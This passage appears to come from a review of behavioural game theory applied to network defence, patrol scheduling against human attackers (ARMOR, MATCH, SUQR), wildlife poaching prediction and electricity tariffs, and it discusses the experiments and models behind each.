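The size of the effect depends heavily on α. At α = 0.65, the attack succeeds with probability 0.47%. At α = 0.85, the defender puts only 0.03 on each parallel edge, and the probability falls to 0.26%, almost the same as for a rational defender.

The size of the harm also depends on how one measures it. If the budget doubles to 12, the biased defender's risk is 7.4 times the rational defender's instead of 2.7 times, but the two risks are then only 0.0045% and 0.0006%. In the simulations in *MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020), a defender with α = 0.4 loses between 2.4 and 18.7 times as much as a rational one, depending on the system. Those ratios are for a strong bias, and they can't show by themselves how much money is at stake.

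The model also assumes, less obviously, that the defender distorts the probability of each step separately and then multiplies the results. If they worked out the true probability for a whole path first and distorted only that, the bias would do no harm here. Because the weighting curve always rises, a 0.25% risk would still seem lower than a 0.67% risk. Software that shows security managers the overall risk of each plan should therefore protect them from this error. Listing a probability for each component makes the error more likely.

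Loss aversion doesn't change how a defender spreads the budget. Each asset is either breached or not, so a defender who minds losses more multiplies the loss from every breach by the same number.

### Several defenders on one network

A power grid or a transport system usually has several owners, each with their own budget and assets to protect. Abdallah and colleagues prove that their model always has an equilibrium in which no defender randomises, but there may be more than one. In one example, two defenders with α = 0.5 have budgets of 16 and 12. In one equilibrium, the first defender's asset has a 0.034% risk and the second's has a 0.0006% risk. In another, the risks are 0.0045% and 0.0013%. Each defender prefers a different equilibrium, and the combined risk is about six times as high in the first equilibrium.

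Abdallah and colleagues measure how bad an equilibrium can get by adapting the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Their "price of behavioral anarchy" divides the true total cost at the worst equilibrium among biased defenders by the lowest cost a rational planner could achieve with their combined budget, B. They prove that this ratio never exceeds e^B, which is about 403 when B = 6, and that some networks come as close to this limit as one likes.

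Long chains approach it. Suppose ten defenders each have a budget of 0.6, and their assets lie in a line with by far the most valuable one in front. A planner would spend the combined budget of 6 on the first edge, because every attack has to cross it. In the equilibrium, each defender protects only the edge leading into their own asset. An attack on the front asset then succeeds 55% of the time instead of 0.25%, and the total cost is at least 200 times the planner's.

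However, ten fully rational defenders could end up in the same equilibrium. Each cares only about the total on the path to their own asset, so none has a reason to move money to the first edge. The worst case therefore comes from self-interest, and bias doesn't make it any worse. Bias may still make the problem harder to fix, because a biased defender would feel less safe moving their 0.6 to the first edge if the others asked, while a rational one would lose nothing by doing so.

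Bias does matter in the paper's case study, a power grid failure scenario in which one operator protects a solar generator and another protects a charging station for electric cars. When both operators are rational, the equilibrium costs no more than the planner's solution, but its cost rises as α falls. The same measure can therefore reflect only self-interest in one network and only misjudgement in another, and a designer would also have to compute it with α = 1 to tell which.

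A biased defender can even help the others. In another example, the first defender has a budget of 5, and the second has 20 and owns an asset behind the first one's. If both are rational, the second spends everything on the last edge, which protects nobody else. The total expected cost is 16.42, and the first defender bears nearly all of it. If the second has α = 0.6, they spend some of the 20 on edges that the first defender also depends on, and the total falls to 1.13. The bias makes the second defender's own asset slightly less safe, but it was so well protected that the added risk hardly matters.

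Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *BASCPS*, simulate the power-grid scenario with and without permission for operators to spend on each other's parts of the network. When one operator has at least 60% of the money, two biased operators (α = 0.6) who may help each other do better than two rational ones who may not. This result reflects how the operators divide their money more than any benefit of bias, since a rational second operator who agreed to help could do at least as well. An authority that wants a safer grid might therefore get more from letting operators share protection than from training them to judge probabilities.

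### Students defending a network

The researchers tested the model on 145 students at Purdue University. Each student played ten rounds on each of two small networks, with 24 units of defence to distribute in each round. After every round they learned whether the attack had succeeded. They received $5 for taking part and another $7.50 for each network on which they had stopped the attack in a randomly chosen round.

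The first network was the example above with its first edge removed, leaving two parallel routes that joined before a single last edge. A rational defender puts all 24 units on that last edge. The students did so in 27% of their decisions.

The second network had two routes of two edges each, with an extra edge crossing from the middle of one route to the middle of the other. The best plan is to put 6 units on each of the four main edges and none on the crossing. The path that uses the crossing also uses one edge from each route, so it has 12 units of protection, the same as the other two paths. Moving a unit to the crossing would weaken one of those two. The plan is best for any α, so probability weighting can't explain spending on the crossing. The crossing got nothing in 29% of decisions.

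Abdallah and colleagues conclude that people have a second habit, called spreading, and model it as a minimum amount that the defender puts on every edge, however useless. Economists had already seen something similar in retirement savings, where people tend to divide their contributions evenly among the funds on offer. Spreading doesn't explain every student's allocation, however. An even split of 24 units over five edges puts about 5 on the critical one, and some students put less there.

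On average, students improved slightly with practice, putting about one more unit on the critical edge by the end of the ten rounds. But 32% of them (47 students) improved, 41% didn't change and 27% (39 students) got worse. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 39 would occur nearly half the time.

### Testing the explanation

Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) report the fullest test in *Network defense and behavioral biases*. They analysed 87 students on five networks, again with 24 units and ten rounds each. They also measured each student's α separately, mostly by having the student play the attacker. For example, a student might choose between a path with two steps, which have 42% and 41% chances of success, and a path whose only uncertain step has a 6% chance. The first path succeeds 17% of the time, but someone with α below about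 0.6 prefers the second.

Most of the measured values of α implied only a mild bias. A fifth of the students were at 0.95 or above, the middle fifth were between 0.80 and 0.90, and only the lowest fifth were below 0.64. If α alone determined how students spent the budget, most of them should have been close to rational. Yet about 40% put less on the critical edge than Woods and colleagues' model allows even for a very low α.

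The model's predictions for the five networks had mixed success. As predicted, students with a lower α put less on the critical edge in two of the three networks that had one, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.23. But they put more on the useless crossing edge, where α should make no difference. The last network had one route with five edges and another with two. Probability weighting should lead people to spend less in total on the longer route, but students with a lower α spent more on it.

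Someone who spread the budget evenly across the edges would put about 17 of the 24 units on the five-edge route, and more than half of the students put more there than on the shorter route. Woods and colleagues found that students who put more on the useless crossing also put less on the critical edge in all three networks that had one. Some students also seemed to prefer stopping the attacker early or late on the path, although the program showed them only the final result. After allowing for these habits, α still predicted spending on the critical edge clearly in one network, weakly in another and not reliably in the third. It still predicted spending on the five-edge route wrongly.

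The measure of α may be flawed. Students with a lower α also answered the attack questions less consistently, and a student who struggles to multiply 42% by 41% without a calculator may choose the simpler path for that reason. A second measure, based on ordinary lotteries, did not correlate significantly with the first. Woods and colleagues accept that they may have been measuring mathematical ability. If so, confusion about how the network works could also explain much of the spreading.

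What α predicts also depends on which probability the model weights. Abdallah and colleagues weight the chance that an attack succeeds, while Woods and colleagues weight the chance that the defence stops it. With α = 0.5, a defender in the same network puts 12 units on the critical edge under the first assumption and about 17 under the second. A student who puts 12 there therefore fits the first model exactly but is too extreme for the second. Woods and colleagues argue that their version is the one consistent with prospect theory, but that depends on the reference point, because the theory weights the probability of the better outcome for gains and of the worse outcome for losses. The students gained money by stopping an attack, whereas a real manager probably thinks of a breach as a loss.

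### When spreading the money is sensible

Putting the whole budget on the critical edge is optimal in the exponential model, where the tenth unit spent on an edge cuts the attacker's remaining chance of success by the same proportion as the first. If returns diminish faster than that, even a rational defender spreads the budget.

Woods and colleagues included a network like this, which they called Yellow. It has the same edges as their Red network, but the first units of budget on each edge do far more to stop an attack than later ones. The table gives the chance of stopping the attack under three plans.

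| Units on the critical edge / on each of the other four | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| 24 / 0 | 73% | 65% |
| 15.6 / 2.1 | 66% | 74% |
| 4.8 / 4.8 | 55% | 72% |

In Yellow, a student who divides the units evenly without thinking does almost as well as possible, and much better than one who puts everything on the critical edge. Real security measures may be more like Yellow. Someone securing a neglected server might close several obvious holes in the first hour and find nothing in the hundredth. If so, spreading is a reasonable habit that students carried into a game where it didn't work. The few students with α of at least 0.9 put less on the critical edge in Yellow than in Red, as the theory predicts, but the others showed no such difference.

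The Red column also suggests why practice helped so little. In Woods and colleagues' model, a student with α = 0.5 stops the attack 68% of the time, against 73% for a rational one. Over ten rounds, the difference is about half a success, too small to notice from wins and losses alone. The students also had little to gain, since a win in the round that counted was worth about $4.30 and the mistake therefore cost them 23 cents on average. The small pricing errors in the fog-computing example also cost the people making them almost nothing. A manager protecting a power station has far more at stake but gets even worse feedback, because serious attacks are rare.

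### Do students stand in for professionals?

Woods and colleagues think the results matter for security experts too. They cite a review of 13 studies that compared students with professionals in various fields. Only one of the studies found that the professionals behaved more as standard theory predicts. Another study found that security professionals calculate expected values better than students but still have systematic biases, such as choosing differently when the same options are reworded. An expert may also follow other people's biases on purpose, because after a breach they will have to justify the plan to their employer, and protecting everything a little is easier to defend than leaving most of the network alone.

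Professionals might do better than the students Woods and colleagues tested. Engineering students were closer to the best plan in three of the five networks, which suggests that training helps with this task. Professionals can also use software to find the smallest cut, while the students had at most a calculator and a table of probabilities. Woods and colleagues reply that people still make most of these decisions, and that experts sometimes ignore better advice from an algorithm.

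No direct test seems to have settled this. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) compares human and automated defenders on a six-node network over 40 rounds. Unlike the automated defenders, the humans tended to repeat a choice that had just worked and avoid one that had just failed. But they were online workers, and the paper calls for a trial with about 175 professional defenders in each group to detect a small effect, which is more people than in either of the student samples.

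### Using the attacker's biases

Attackers have biases too, and some researchers now want to exploit them. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) describes the study of how attackers think during an attack as a young field, and traces much of the recent work to a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from that programme. Over two days, 61 people with hacking skills tried to break into a simulated small-business network and steal data. For 41 of them, the researchers planted cues meant to trigger particular biases, such as loss aversion or a reluctance to abandon an approach after investing effort in it. The other 20 attacked the same network without the cues.

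The attackers who encountered the cues made less progress (p = 0.0495). The second of the two groups with cues aimed 50% of its commands at machines on the real attack path, compared with 68% for the control group. Attackers with cues also set off more security alerts on one of the machines studied. Some individual cues had no clear effect.

These results are promising for defenders, but they are weaker evidence about bias. The control group saw no decoys at all, and a decoy can waste a rational attacker's time too, because anyone who finds what looks like a useful shortcut has good reason to try it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a control group that saw equally believable decoys that weren't designed to exploit loss aversion. The groups also took part at different times between July 2024 and March 2025, and most participants never got past the second of twelve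 stages, which leaves little room to compare their progress.

A defender can benefit from attackers' biases without knowing about them. In Abdallah and colleagues' model, the defender plans for an attacker who finds the best path, so a biased attacker can do no better than the plan assumes. With the two paths from the student experiment, an attacker with α = 0.5 picks the one that succeeds 6% of the time over the one that succeeds 17% of the time. The rational model therefore overestimates this attacker's chance of success, which leaves the defender safer than predicted. A defender who relied on the bias and moved protection from the 17% path to the 6% path would be more exposed to an attacker who multiplied the probabilities correctly.

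## Scheduling patrols against human attackers

An attacker who watches a fixed patrol schedule can learn where the gaps are. If the patrols are random, watching reveals only the odds. A security game is a model of this situation. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker observes these probabilities and picks one target. (Games in which one side commits first and the other responds are called Stackelberg games.)

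Police and coastal patrols have used schedules computed with game theory, and researchers have tested the theory on hundreds of people. In those tests, defences that allowed for human error usually did better than ones that assumed a rational attacker. Applying the same models to real poachers proved much harder.

### The airport system

The best-known early system is ARMOR, which Pita, Jain and colleagues built for the Los Angeles airport police and described in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009). It has scheduled checkpoints on the roads into the airport since August 2007 and assigned dog patrols to terminals since November 2007. The police had previously alternated their checkpoints rather than randomising them.

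ARMOR gives more weight to more important targets. Suppose the police can put checkpoints on only two of three roads, and two of the roads are much more important than the third. ARMOR might assign a 70% probability to the important pair and 15% to each of the other pairs, then use those probabilities to draw a pair at random for each shift. Officers can override the result, but the program warns them when an override conflicts with the probabilities.

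The model includes several types of attacker, such as petty criminals and well-funded terrorists, because the police don't know whom they will face. Each type has its own payoffs, but every type knows the exact odds and chooses the best target without error. Pita and colleagues calculated that three dog units scheduled by ARMOR protect the airport better than six assigned to terminals with equal probability. This shows the value of weighting the targets, but it can't test the assumption of rationality, because the calculation assumes a rational attacker.

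In games like ARMOR's, the police can use the same plan even if the assumption that a rational attacker has watched the patrols is wrong. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that the best plan to commit to in these games is also a Nash equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once.

### Two targets and one patrol

Suppose one patrol protects two targets. The defender loses 8 if the first is attacked while unguarded, 2 if the second is, and nothing if the attacked target is guarded. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum.

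If the patrol guards the first target with probability x, the attacker can expect 8(1 − x) there and 2x at the second. Both equal 1.60 when x = 0.8. Raising or lowering x would make one target worth more than 1.60, and a rational attacker would choose it. The rational plan therefore guards the first target 80% of the time.

Now suppose the attacker follows quantal response instead. With the logit formula, the probability of attacking target t is

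q_t = exp(λU_t) / Σ exp(λU_s), where U_t = x_t P_t + (1 − x_t) R_t.

Here x_t is the probability that the defender guards target t, R_t is the attacker's reward if the target is unguarded, and P_t is the attacker's (usually negative) payoff if it is guarded.

If the defender guards the first target 85% of the time, attacking the first is worth 1.20 to the attacker and attacking the second is worth 1.70. An attacker with λ = 1 attacks the second 62% of the time.

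| Time spent guarding the first target | Loss to a quantal attacker (λ = 1) | Loss to a perfect maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 85% | 1.51 | 1.70 |

The defender gains 0.09 by moving to 85% if the attacker is as careless as expected, but loses 0.10 if the attacker is perfectly rational. The move helps as long as λ is below about 2.8.

Under the 80% plan, the defender loses 1.60 on average against any attacker, even one who tosses a coin, because the average loss is the same whichever target is attacked. So in a zero-sum game, a defender who wrongly assumes the attacker is rational misses a chance to do better but doesn't lose more than expected.

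### When the attacker's mistakes hurt the defender

That protection disappears when the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose the attacker gains 5 from either target if it is unguarded, while the defender loses 2 at the first and 8 at the second.

The best plan against a fully rational attacker is to guard the first target just under half the time. The attacker then slightly prefers the first target, where the defender expects to lose only 1. But the second target is worth almost as much to the attacker, and there the defender expects to lose 4. An attacker with λ = 1 picks each target about half the time, so the defender loses 2.50 on average.

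One remedy is to plan for the quantal attacker. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita et al., 2012) proposes another, called MATCH, which limits the damage from each of the attacker's mistakes without predicting which ones the attacker will make. If the attacker picks a target other than the best one, the defender's extra loss can be at most β times what the attacker gives up.

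With β = 1, MATCH guards the first target 35% of the time. An attacker who chooses the second target gets 1.75 instead of 3.25, and the defender's loss rises by the same 1.5, from 1.30 to 2.80. With β = 0, MATCH gives the same guarantee as maximin, the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. With a very large β, it gives the plan for a fully rational attacker.

| Plan | Time spent guarding the first target | Loss to a perfect maximiser | Loss to a quantal attacker (λ = 1) | Worst case |
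|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | just under 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| MATCH (β = 1) | 35% | 1.30 | 1.57 | 2.80 |
| Best plan for λ = 1 | 29% | 1.42 | 1.52 | 2.32 |
| Maximin | 20% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from replacing the rational plan with either MATCH or the quantal plan, which differ by only 0.05 against the quantal attacker. In the zero-sum example, MATCH would produce the 80% plan for any β, because a mistake by the attacker never leaves the defender worse off.

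### What human attackers did

To find out how people choose, researchers built an online game based on the Los Angeles airport, which has eight terminals. Guards stand behind three of the game's eight gates. The player sees each gate's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded, then picks one to open.

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) used this game to compare ten defence plans on seven sets of payoffs. Between 80 and 91 online workers played each of the 70 combinations, for 50 cents plus a cent per point. The quantal plans did significantly better than the rational one in six of the seven sets and better than maximin in all seven. They also beat COBRA, the previous leading method, in five. COBRA assumes the attacker picks some target within a fixed distance of the best, and is designed for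 whichever of these is worst for the defender.

Quantal response always predicts the same most likely target as the rational model, because it only adds noise to the same expected payoffs. Both models were wrong about 67% of individual choices, but the quantal model was better at predicting how those choices would be spread over the gates. In one set of payoffs, COBRA left a gate almost unguarded because the attacker's reward there was only 1 and the penalty was 10. About a tenth of the players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 for each successful attack there.

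Prospect theory did not help the defender much. The quantal plans significantly outperformed a plan that assumed an attacker with the standard prospect-theory parameters in all seven sets. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the assumed attacker never makes random errors. When Yang and colleagues let this attacker choose any nearly best gate, the quantal plans won clearly in only four sets. But the same change didn't help the prospect-theory plan when its parameters were fitted to earlier players.

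Pita and colleagues then tested MATCH against the quantal plans on 363 people who played 8,823 games. In 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. The players' choices were statistically incompatible with the quantal predictions in 83 of the 100.

A wrong λ could have explained MATCH's wins, so Pita and colleagues re-estimated it for 15 of the 42 sets where MATCH had won, and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. With the new values, MATCH still won in 8 sets, and neither method clearly won in the other 7. Because all 15 sets came from MATCH's wins, the result doesn't show how re-estimation would have done overall. But the new estimates didn't make the model fit in any of the 15, which suggests that a badly chosen λ wasn't the only problem.

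### A different utility function

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random errors but replaced the expected payoff. In their model, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), the attacker adds up three pieces of information:

Û_t = w₁x_t + w₂R_t + w₃P_t, and q_t = exp(Û_t) / Σ exp(Û_s).

A separate precision λ is no longer needed, because larger weights have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues estimated w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37 and w₃ = 0.15 from 33 people who played ten games. At these weights, a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of meeting a guard deters players about as much as a 2.7-point drop in reward.

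If one gate has a reward of 8, a penalty of 3 and a 59% chance of a guard, and another has a reward of 1, a penalty of 10 and a 5% chance, their expected payoffs are 1.51 and 0.45. Quantal response with λ = 0.76 therefore predicts that players will choose the first gate more than twice as often as the second. SUQR predicts that they will choose the second more than five times as often as the first, because the second is nearly unguarded. This could explain why so many of the earlier players chose a gate like the second.

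No curved utility function for the prizes can reproduce SUQR. If a guard is certain to be at a gate, the reward there can't affect the expected utility of attacking it, but in SUQR a larger reward still makes the gate more attractive. In a test on 100 sets of payoffs, the players' choices were statistically compatible with SUQR in 51% of the sets and with quantal response in 8%. The test was somewhat biased towards SUQR, because its weights came from the same experiment as the test data, while the λ for quantal response came from an older one.

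A defence based on SUQR also did better than MATCH. The table shows the number of payoff sets in which the first defence was significantly better or worse than the second. The last five rows come from Nguyen and colleagues, whose experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games.

| Defences compared | Attackers | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal against rational | Online workers | 6 | 1 | 0 |
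| MATCH against quantal | Online workers | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SUQR against MATCH | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR against improved MATCH | Online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SUQR against rational | Intelligence experts | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| SUQR against MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR against MATCH, 24 targets | Online workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved version of MATCH used SUQR's utility function and a β tuned with SUQR. It did almost as well as the SUQR defence, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from knowing what attracts attackers. Once the defender knows that, it matters less whether they predict attackers' mistakes or just limit the damage from them.

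The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat closer to rational than the online workers (λ = 0.91 against 0.77), but the rational defence still didn't win on any set of payoffs against them. This result is more impressive because the SUQR defence used weights from the online workers, not from the experts.

The weights can change from game to game, though. When Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the weight on the guards' probability for a game with 24 targets and nine guards, it went from −9.85 to −15.29, and the SUQR defence did better. They didn't test a risk-averse attacker who makes random errors, the combination that fitted matching pennies so well. Some of SUQR's advantage over quantal response may therefore come from ordinary risk aversion.

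These players also knew the exact odds, which real attackers would have to estimate by watching patrols. People who see only a few patrols may rely too much on an initial guess that the guards cover every target equally. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* cites an earlier experiment with limited observation in which a defence that assumed this anchoring bias did best. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* finds that people weighted probabilities in a way that contradicts prospect theory, although a combination of prospect theory and SUQR predicted their choices better.

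### Insurance against the wrong attacker model

A defender rarely has enough data on real attackers to fit any of these models. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning for a quantal attacker is worthwhile even if the real attacker makes some other kind of error. It names PROTECT, a patrol system for US ports, as the first field use of quantal response. Its own study simulates a defender placing decoys on a network of 16 devices with real software vulnerabilities.

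The rational plan in their simulation has the same weakness as the one in the second example above. It makes several targets equally attractive and relies on the attacker choosing the one the defender prefers. In one version of the game, the defender should get −76.9 under this plan but gets about −77.4 against quantal attackers. In a version with a different severity score, the defender should get −63.1 but gets about −80. A plan designed for a quantal attacker with λ = 2 gets −65.5 in that version if the attacker behaves as assumed.

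Rahman and colleagues then tested the λ = 2 plan for the first version against 18 kinds of attacker, including some whose errors followed other rules. It beat the rational plan against 12 of them and roughly tied with it against two. It did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four, who always or often picked exactly the target predicted in the rational plan.

The quantal plan therefore sacrifices little, but in that version of the game its average gain over the rational plan across different values of λ is also small, at about 0.2 points, or a quarter of one percent. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 variants of the game. One variant with the same main payoff settings as the original shows a gain of at least 71%, which is hard to reconcile with that small average gain.

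They also take typical values of λ from laboratory games with payoffs from −10 to 10, but payoffs in their network reach about 100. Since λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, a laboratory estimate of 0.76 would correspond to about 0.08 in their network, well below the range of 0.5 to 50 in their main robustness test.

The study doesn't compare the quantal plan with MATCH, which also guards against unfavourable ties. A defender who worries mainly about ties may not need a model of human error. A defender who knows only a range for λ can plan for the average or the worst case over that range. In this simulation, both approaches did about 0.03 points better on average than assuming λ = 2.

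An attacker's errors can increase the defender's loss, even when the defender plans for them correctly. In the second example above, the lowest possible loss is 1.00 against a perfect attacker and 1.52 against one with λ = 1. It is also 1.00 against an attacker who chooses completely at random, because the defender can guard the more valuable target all the time. Rahman and colleagues find the same pattern in an eight-device network, where a moderately confused attacker does the most damage.

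### From attackers in a game to poachers in a park

Wildlife rangers face a similar scheduling problem. Poachers hide wire snares over thousands of square kilometres, and a few patrols have to find them. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) began in 2014 with SUQR as its model of poachers. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that later versions moved to statistical and machine-learning models that predict where poaching will occur.

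In the online game, researchers know the reward at each gate, the chance that it is guarded and which gate each player chose. In a park, they have to guess what a snare in each place is worth to a poacher and how likely the poacher thinks rangers are to come. They see the poacher's choice only if rangers find the snare.

*Taking it for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017) uses 14 years of records from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area and divides the area into 2,522 squares of one square kilometre. Rangers can't visit every square regularly, and they often miss snares in dense grass, so a record of "no snares" may be wrong.

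Suppose poachers set snares in each of two areas in 20% of months. If rangers detect this activity 80% of the time in one area and 20% in the other, their records will show snares in 16% of months in the first area and 4% in the second. A model that doesn't account for missed snares will wrongly estimate that poaching is four times as common in the first area. If rangers then visit the second area less, they will find even fewer snares there, and the records will seem to confirm the model's estimate.

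Rangers also rarely find signs of poaching. *Stay Ahead of Poachers (2019)* reports as many as 200 negative records for each positive one. At that ratio, a model that never predicts poaching would match 99.5% of the records but be useless to rangers.

CAPTURE, an early attempt to deal with hidden snares, modeled poachers' attacks and rangers' chances of detecting them separately. But as Gholami and colleagues point out, it used the same parameters for the whole protected area, even though poachers behave differently in different places. It also needed the current year's patrol records to predict that year's attacks, so it couldn't forecast them. A simpler model that combined many decision trees (sets of yes-or-no rules learned from the data) made better predictions.

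Gholami and colleagues added a model of how poaching spreads over space and time, but used it only where rangers had patrolled regularly and found a lot. They then ran a five-month controlled field test in which rangers walked about 452 kilometres across 27 areas. The rangers found more than three times as much snaring activity in the areas with high predicted risk as in those with low predicted risk, and twelve times as much per kilometre walked. (Both figures can be right because rangers walked much further in the low-risk areas.)

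This is good evidence that the forecasts can help rangers find snares. An earlier one-month test of the decision-tree model was also promising, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports further field tests in Uganda and Cambodia. The field tests didn't compare the forecasts with SUQR's predictions, so they don't rule out that poachers follow SUQR. The researchers changed methods because their data were good enough to forecast where snares would turn up, but not to explain reliably why poachers chose those places.

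More flexible models don't necessarily solve the data problem. Kong and colleagues train on at most three years of records, because changes in staffing, prices and land use make older data misleading. Their model, WildFlow, models poaching and its detection separately, as CAPTURE did, and uses a neural network to refine a simple linear model's forecast. They tested it on high-risk parts of two Ugandan parks, scoring how well it ranked places with recorded poaching above the others, where 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.411 in Murchison Falls, against 0.384 for the best alternative, and 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth, against 0.186.

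In Queen Elizabeth, that best alternative was logistic regression, which beat four neural networks and a Gaussian process, a method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. WildFlow wasn't the best model in every year, and its field pilots haven't happened yet.

Poachers also respond to patrols. More patrolling in one square reduces poaching there but pushes some of it into neighbouring squares, so WildFlow takes the previous month's patrols into account. But if rangers always go where the latest forecast is highest, poachers may learn to expect them there, so the routes still need to be partly random.

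## Electricity tariffs and household consumption

An electricity supplier can announce higher prices for the busiest hours in advance so that households will move some of their use to other times. The supplier has to be ready for the highest peak of the year, when power is very expensive. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, show a week in which the wholesale price was below $60 per megawatt-hour most of the time but rose above $1,000 at critical peaks. Yet more than 94% of US households paid the same price at every hour in 2018.

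Choosing when to use electricity is a game if the price depends on when others use it. Suppose ten households each run a washing machine at 6 p.m. or 10 p.m., and a wash costs 10 cents plus 1 cent for every machine running at that hour. If all ten wash at 6 p.m., each pays 20 cents, and a household that moved alone to 10 p.m. would pay 11. But if they all move, they create a new peak. In equilibrium, five households wash at each hour and each pays 15 cents, because any household that switched would pay 16.

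Suppliers have struggled to get people to join such schemes. *Towards a Consumer-Centric Grid* (2015) attributes this partly to models that assume rational customers, and recommends prospect theory instead. The models that followed are weak evidence for that explanation. The most carefully developed one is about ordinary risk aversion, and field data point to inattention and misread prices.

### Load shifting with distorted probabilities

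*Load Shifting in the Smart Grid* (Wang, Saad and colleagues, 2015) models customers who can join a load-shifting programme at 18:00, 19:00 or 20:00, or stay out. Once a customer joins, the programme moves part of any electricity use above a target into the next hour. Customers randomise among these options, and each one weights the probabilities of the others' choices using Prelec's formula before working out the expected bill.

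In a simulation with six customers, mild distortion raised participation at 19:00 and strong distortion lowered it. The effect reversed at an α of about 0.56. Wang and colleagues conclude that slight irrationality may help the power company. They used load data from Miami International Airport because household data were private.

The simulation is weak evidence for that threshold. In each round, it moves some probability to the customer's cheapest option and cuts the probabilities of all the others by the same proportion. Wang and colleagues list the results for one customer from five starting points. Without distortion, the customer's probability of staying out ranged from 7% to 35%, depending only on where the simulation started. With α = 0.7, every probability except that of joining at 20:00 was a third lower in all five cases. We would see this pattern if both versions were converging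 on joining at 20:00 for certain and the distorted one got closer before it stopped.

Wang and colleagues say the extra participation occurs because distortion makes bills look higher. Distortion does have this effect, because the weights don't have to add up to 1. If each of the five other customers is equally likely to choose any of the four options, α = 0.7 makes the expected bill look 91% higher. But this happens whichever option the customer chooses, so it gives them no reason to prefer one over another.

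The billing formula is also strange for a programme meant to reduce peaks. The price per unit is proportional to the customer's share of the total load in that hour. A customer who uses 2 units pays twice as much per unit when the total load is 10 as when it is 20, so the same amount of electricity is cheapest at the peak. If all customers had identical loads, nobody would gain by shifting.

### Selling power now or later

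*Managing Price Uncertainty in Prosumer-Centric Energy Trading* (El Rahi, Etesami and colleagues, 2017) studies households with solar panels and batteries. Each household decides how much electricity to buy or sell now, at a price that rises with total demand. It can later sell whatever is left in its battery, at a price it doesn't yet know. In the rational version of the model, the household cares only about its average profit. In the prospect-theory version, it compares its profit with a reference point, the profit it has come to expect.

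The results depend heavily on that reference point. In a simulation with nine households, total demand was about 145 kilowatt-hours when the reference point was very low, because nearly every outcome counted as a gain. At a reference point of $0.50, demand dropped to about 130 because households sold more at the known price to avoid possible losses. Demand rose again as the reference point increased from $0.50 to $2, because the current profit looked like a loss and households kept more energy in the hope of a high price later.

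In El Rahi and colleagues' model, a power company that set its price for rational households lost up to 15% of its profit. The loss was largest at a reference point of $2 and almost zero below $1. They didn't measure any real household's reference point, so a supplier can't tell from the model whether to expect such a loss. They also say that irrationality matters more in larger grids, since the gap in demand reached 100 kilowatt-hours with 50 households. That is 2 kilowatt-hours per household, compared with up to 1.7 with nine households, so most of the growth comes from adding households.

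Prospect theory has also inspired new ways to pay for load shifting. In *Mean Field Games in Nudge Systems for Societal Networks*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2015) simulate 50 Texas homes that earn tickets for a $15 weekly lottery, for example by setting the air conditioning 1°C warmer when demand peaks. The lottery gave the homes about twice as much value as a fixed reward, and the supplier about 20% more profit. The assumed utility function favours this result, because it makes a household that has been losing prefer a gamble to a guaranteed payment equal to the gamble's average value.

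### A game with infinitely many equilibria

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues ask a more general question, which is what happens to the set of Nash equilibria when households stop maximising their expected payoff. In their electricity example, household i will use y_i units. It buys x_i units in advance at a price p, and settles the difference later at a random price ξ. If it bought too little, it pays for the rest, and if it bought too much, it gets a refund. Every household also loses something when the average purchase, x̄, differs from the average use, ȳ. The payoff is

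b − a(x̄ − ȳ)² − p x_i − (y_i − x_i)ξ,

where a and b are constants.

In their simulations, two households use 7 and 4 units, and a is 0.5. The later price is 10 with probability ¼ and 50 with probability ¾, so it averages 40. If N households maximise their expected payoffs, the equilibrium condition is

Σx = Σy − N²(p − 40)/(2a).

This determines only the total, not how the households split it. When p is 40, the two households must buy 11 units between them. Suppose they buy 9 and 2. The first household has 2 units too many, and will gain 20 if the later price is 50 and lose 60 if it is 10. Since 50 is three times as likely as 10, this is a fair bet. The second household is 2 units short, so it has made the opposite bet, which is also fair. Risk-neutral people don't mind fair bets, so neither household has a reason to change. The same is true of every other split, so there are uncountably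 many equilibria.

### What a concave value function removes

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues then apply a value function v to each payoff before averaging. If v is strictly concave, like a risk-averse person's utility function, the household dislikes fair bets. This eliminates every equilibrium in which the household buys more or less than it uses. Krishnan and colleagues call these equilibria asymmetric because the household's payoff depends on the later price. Symmetric equilibria, in which the household buys exactly what it will use, remain.

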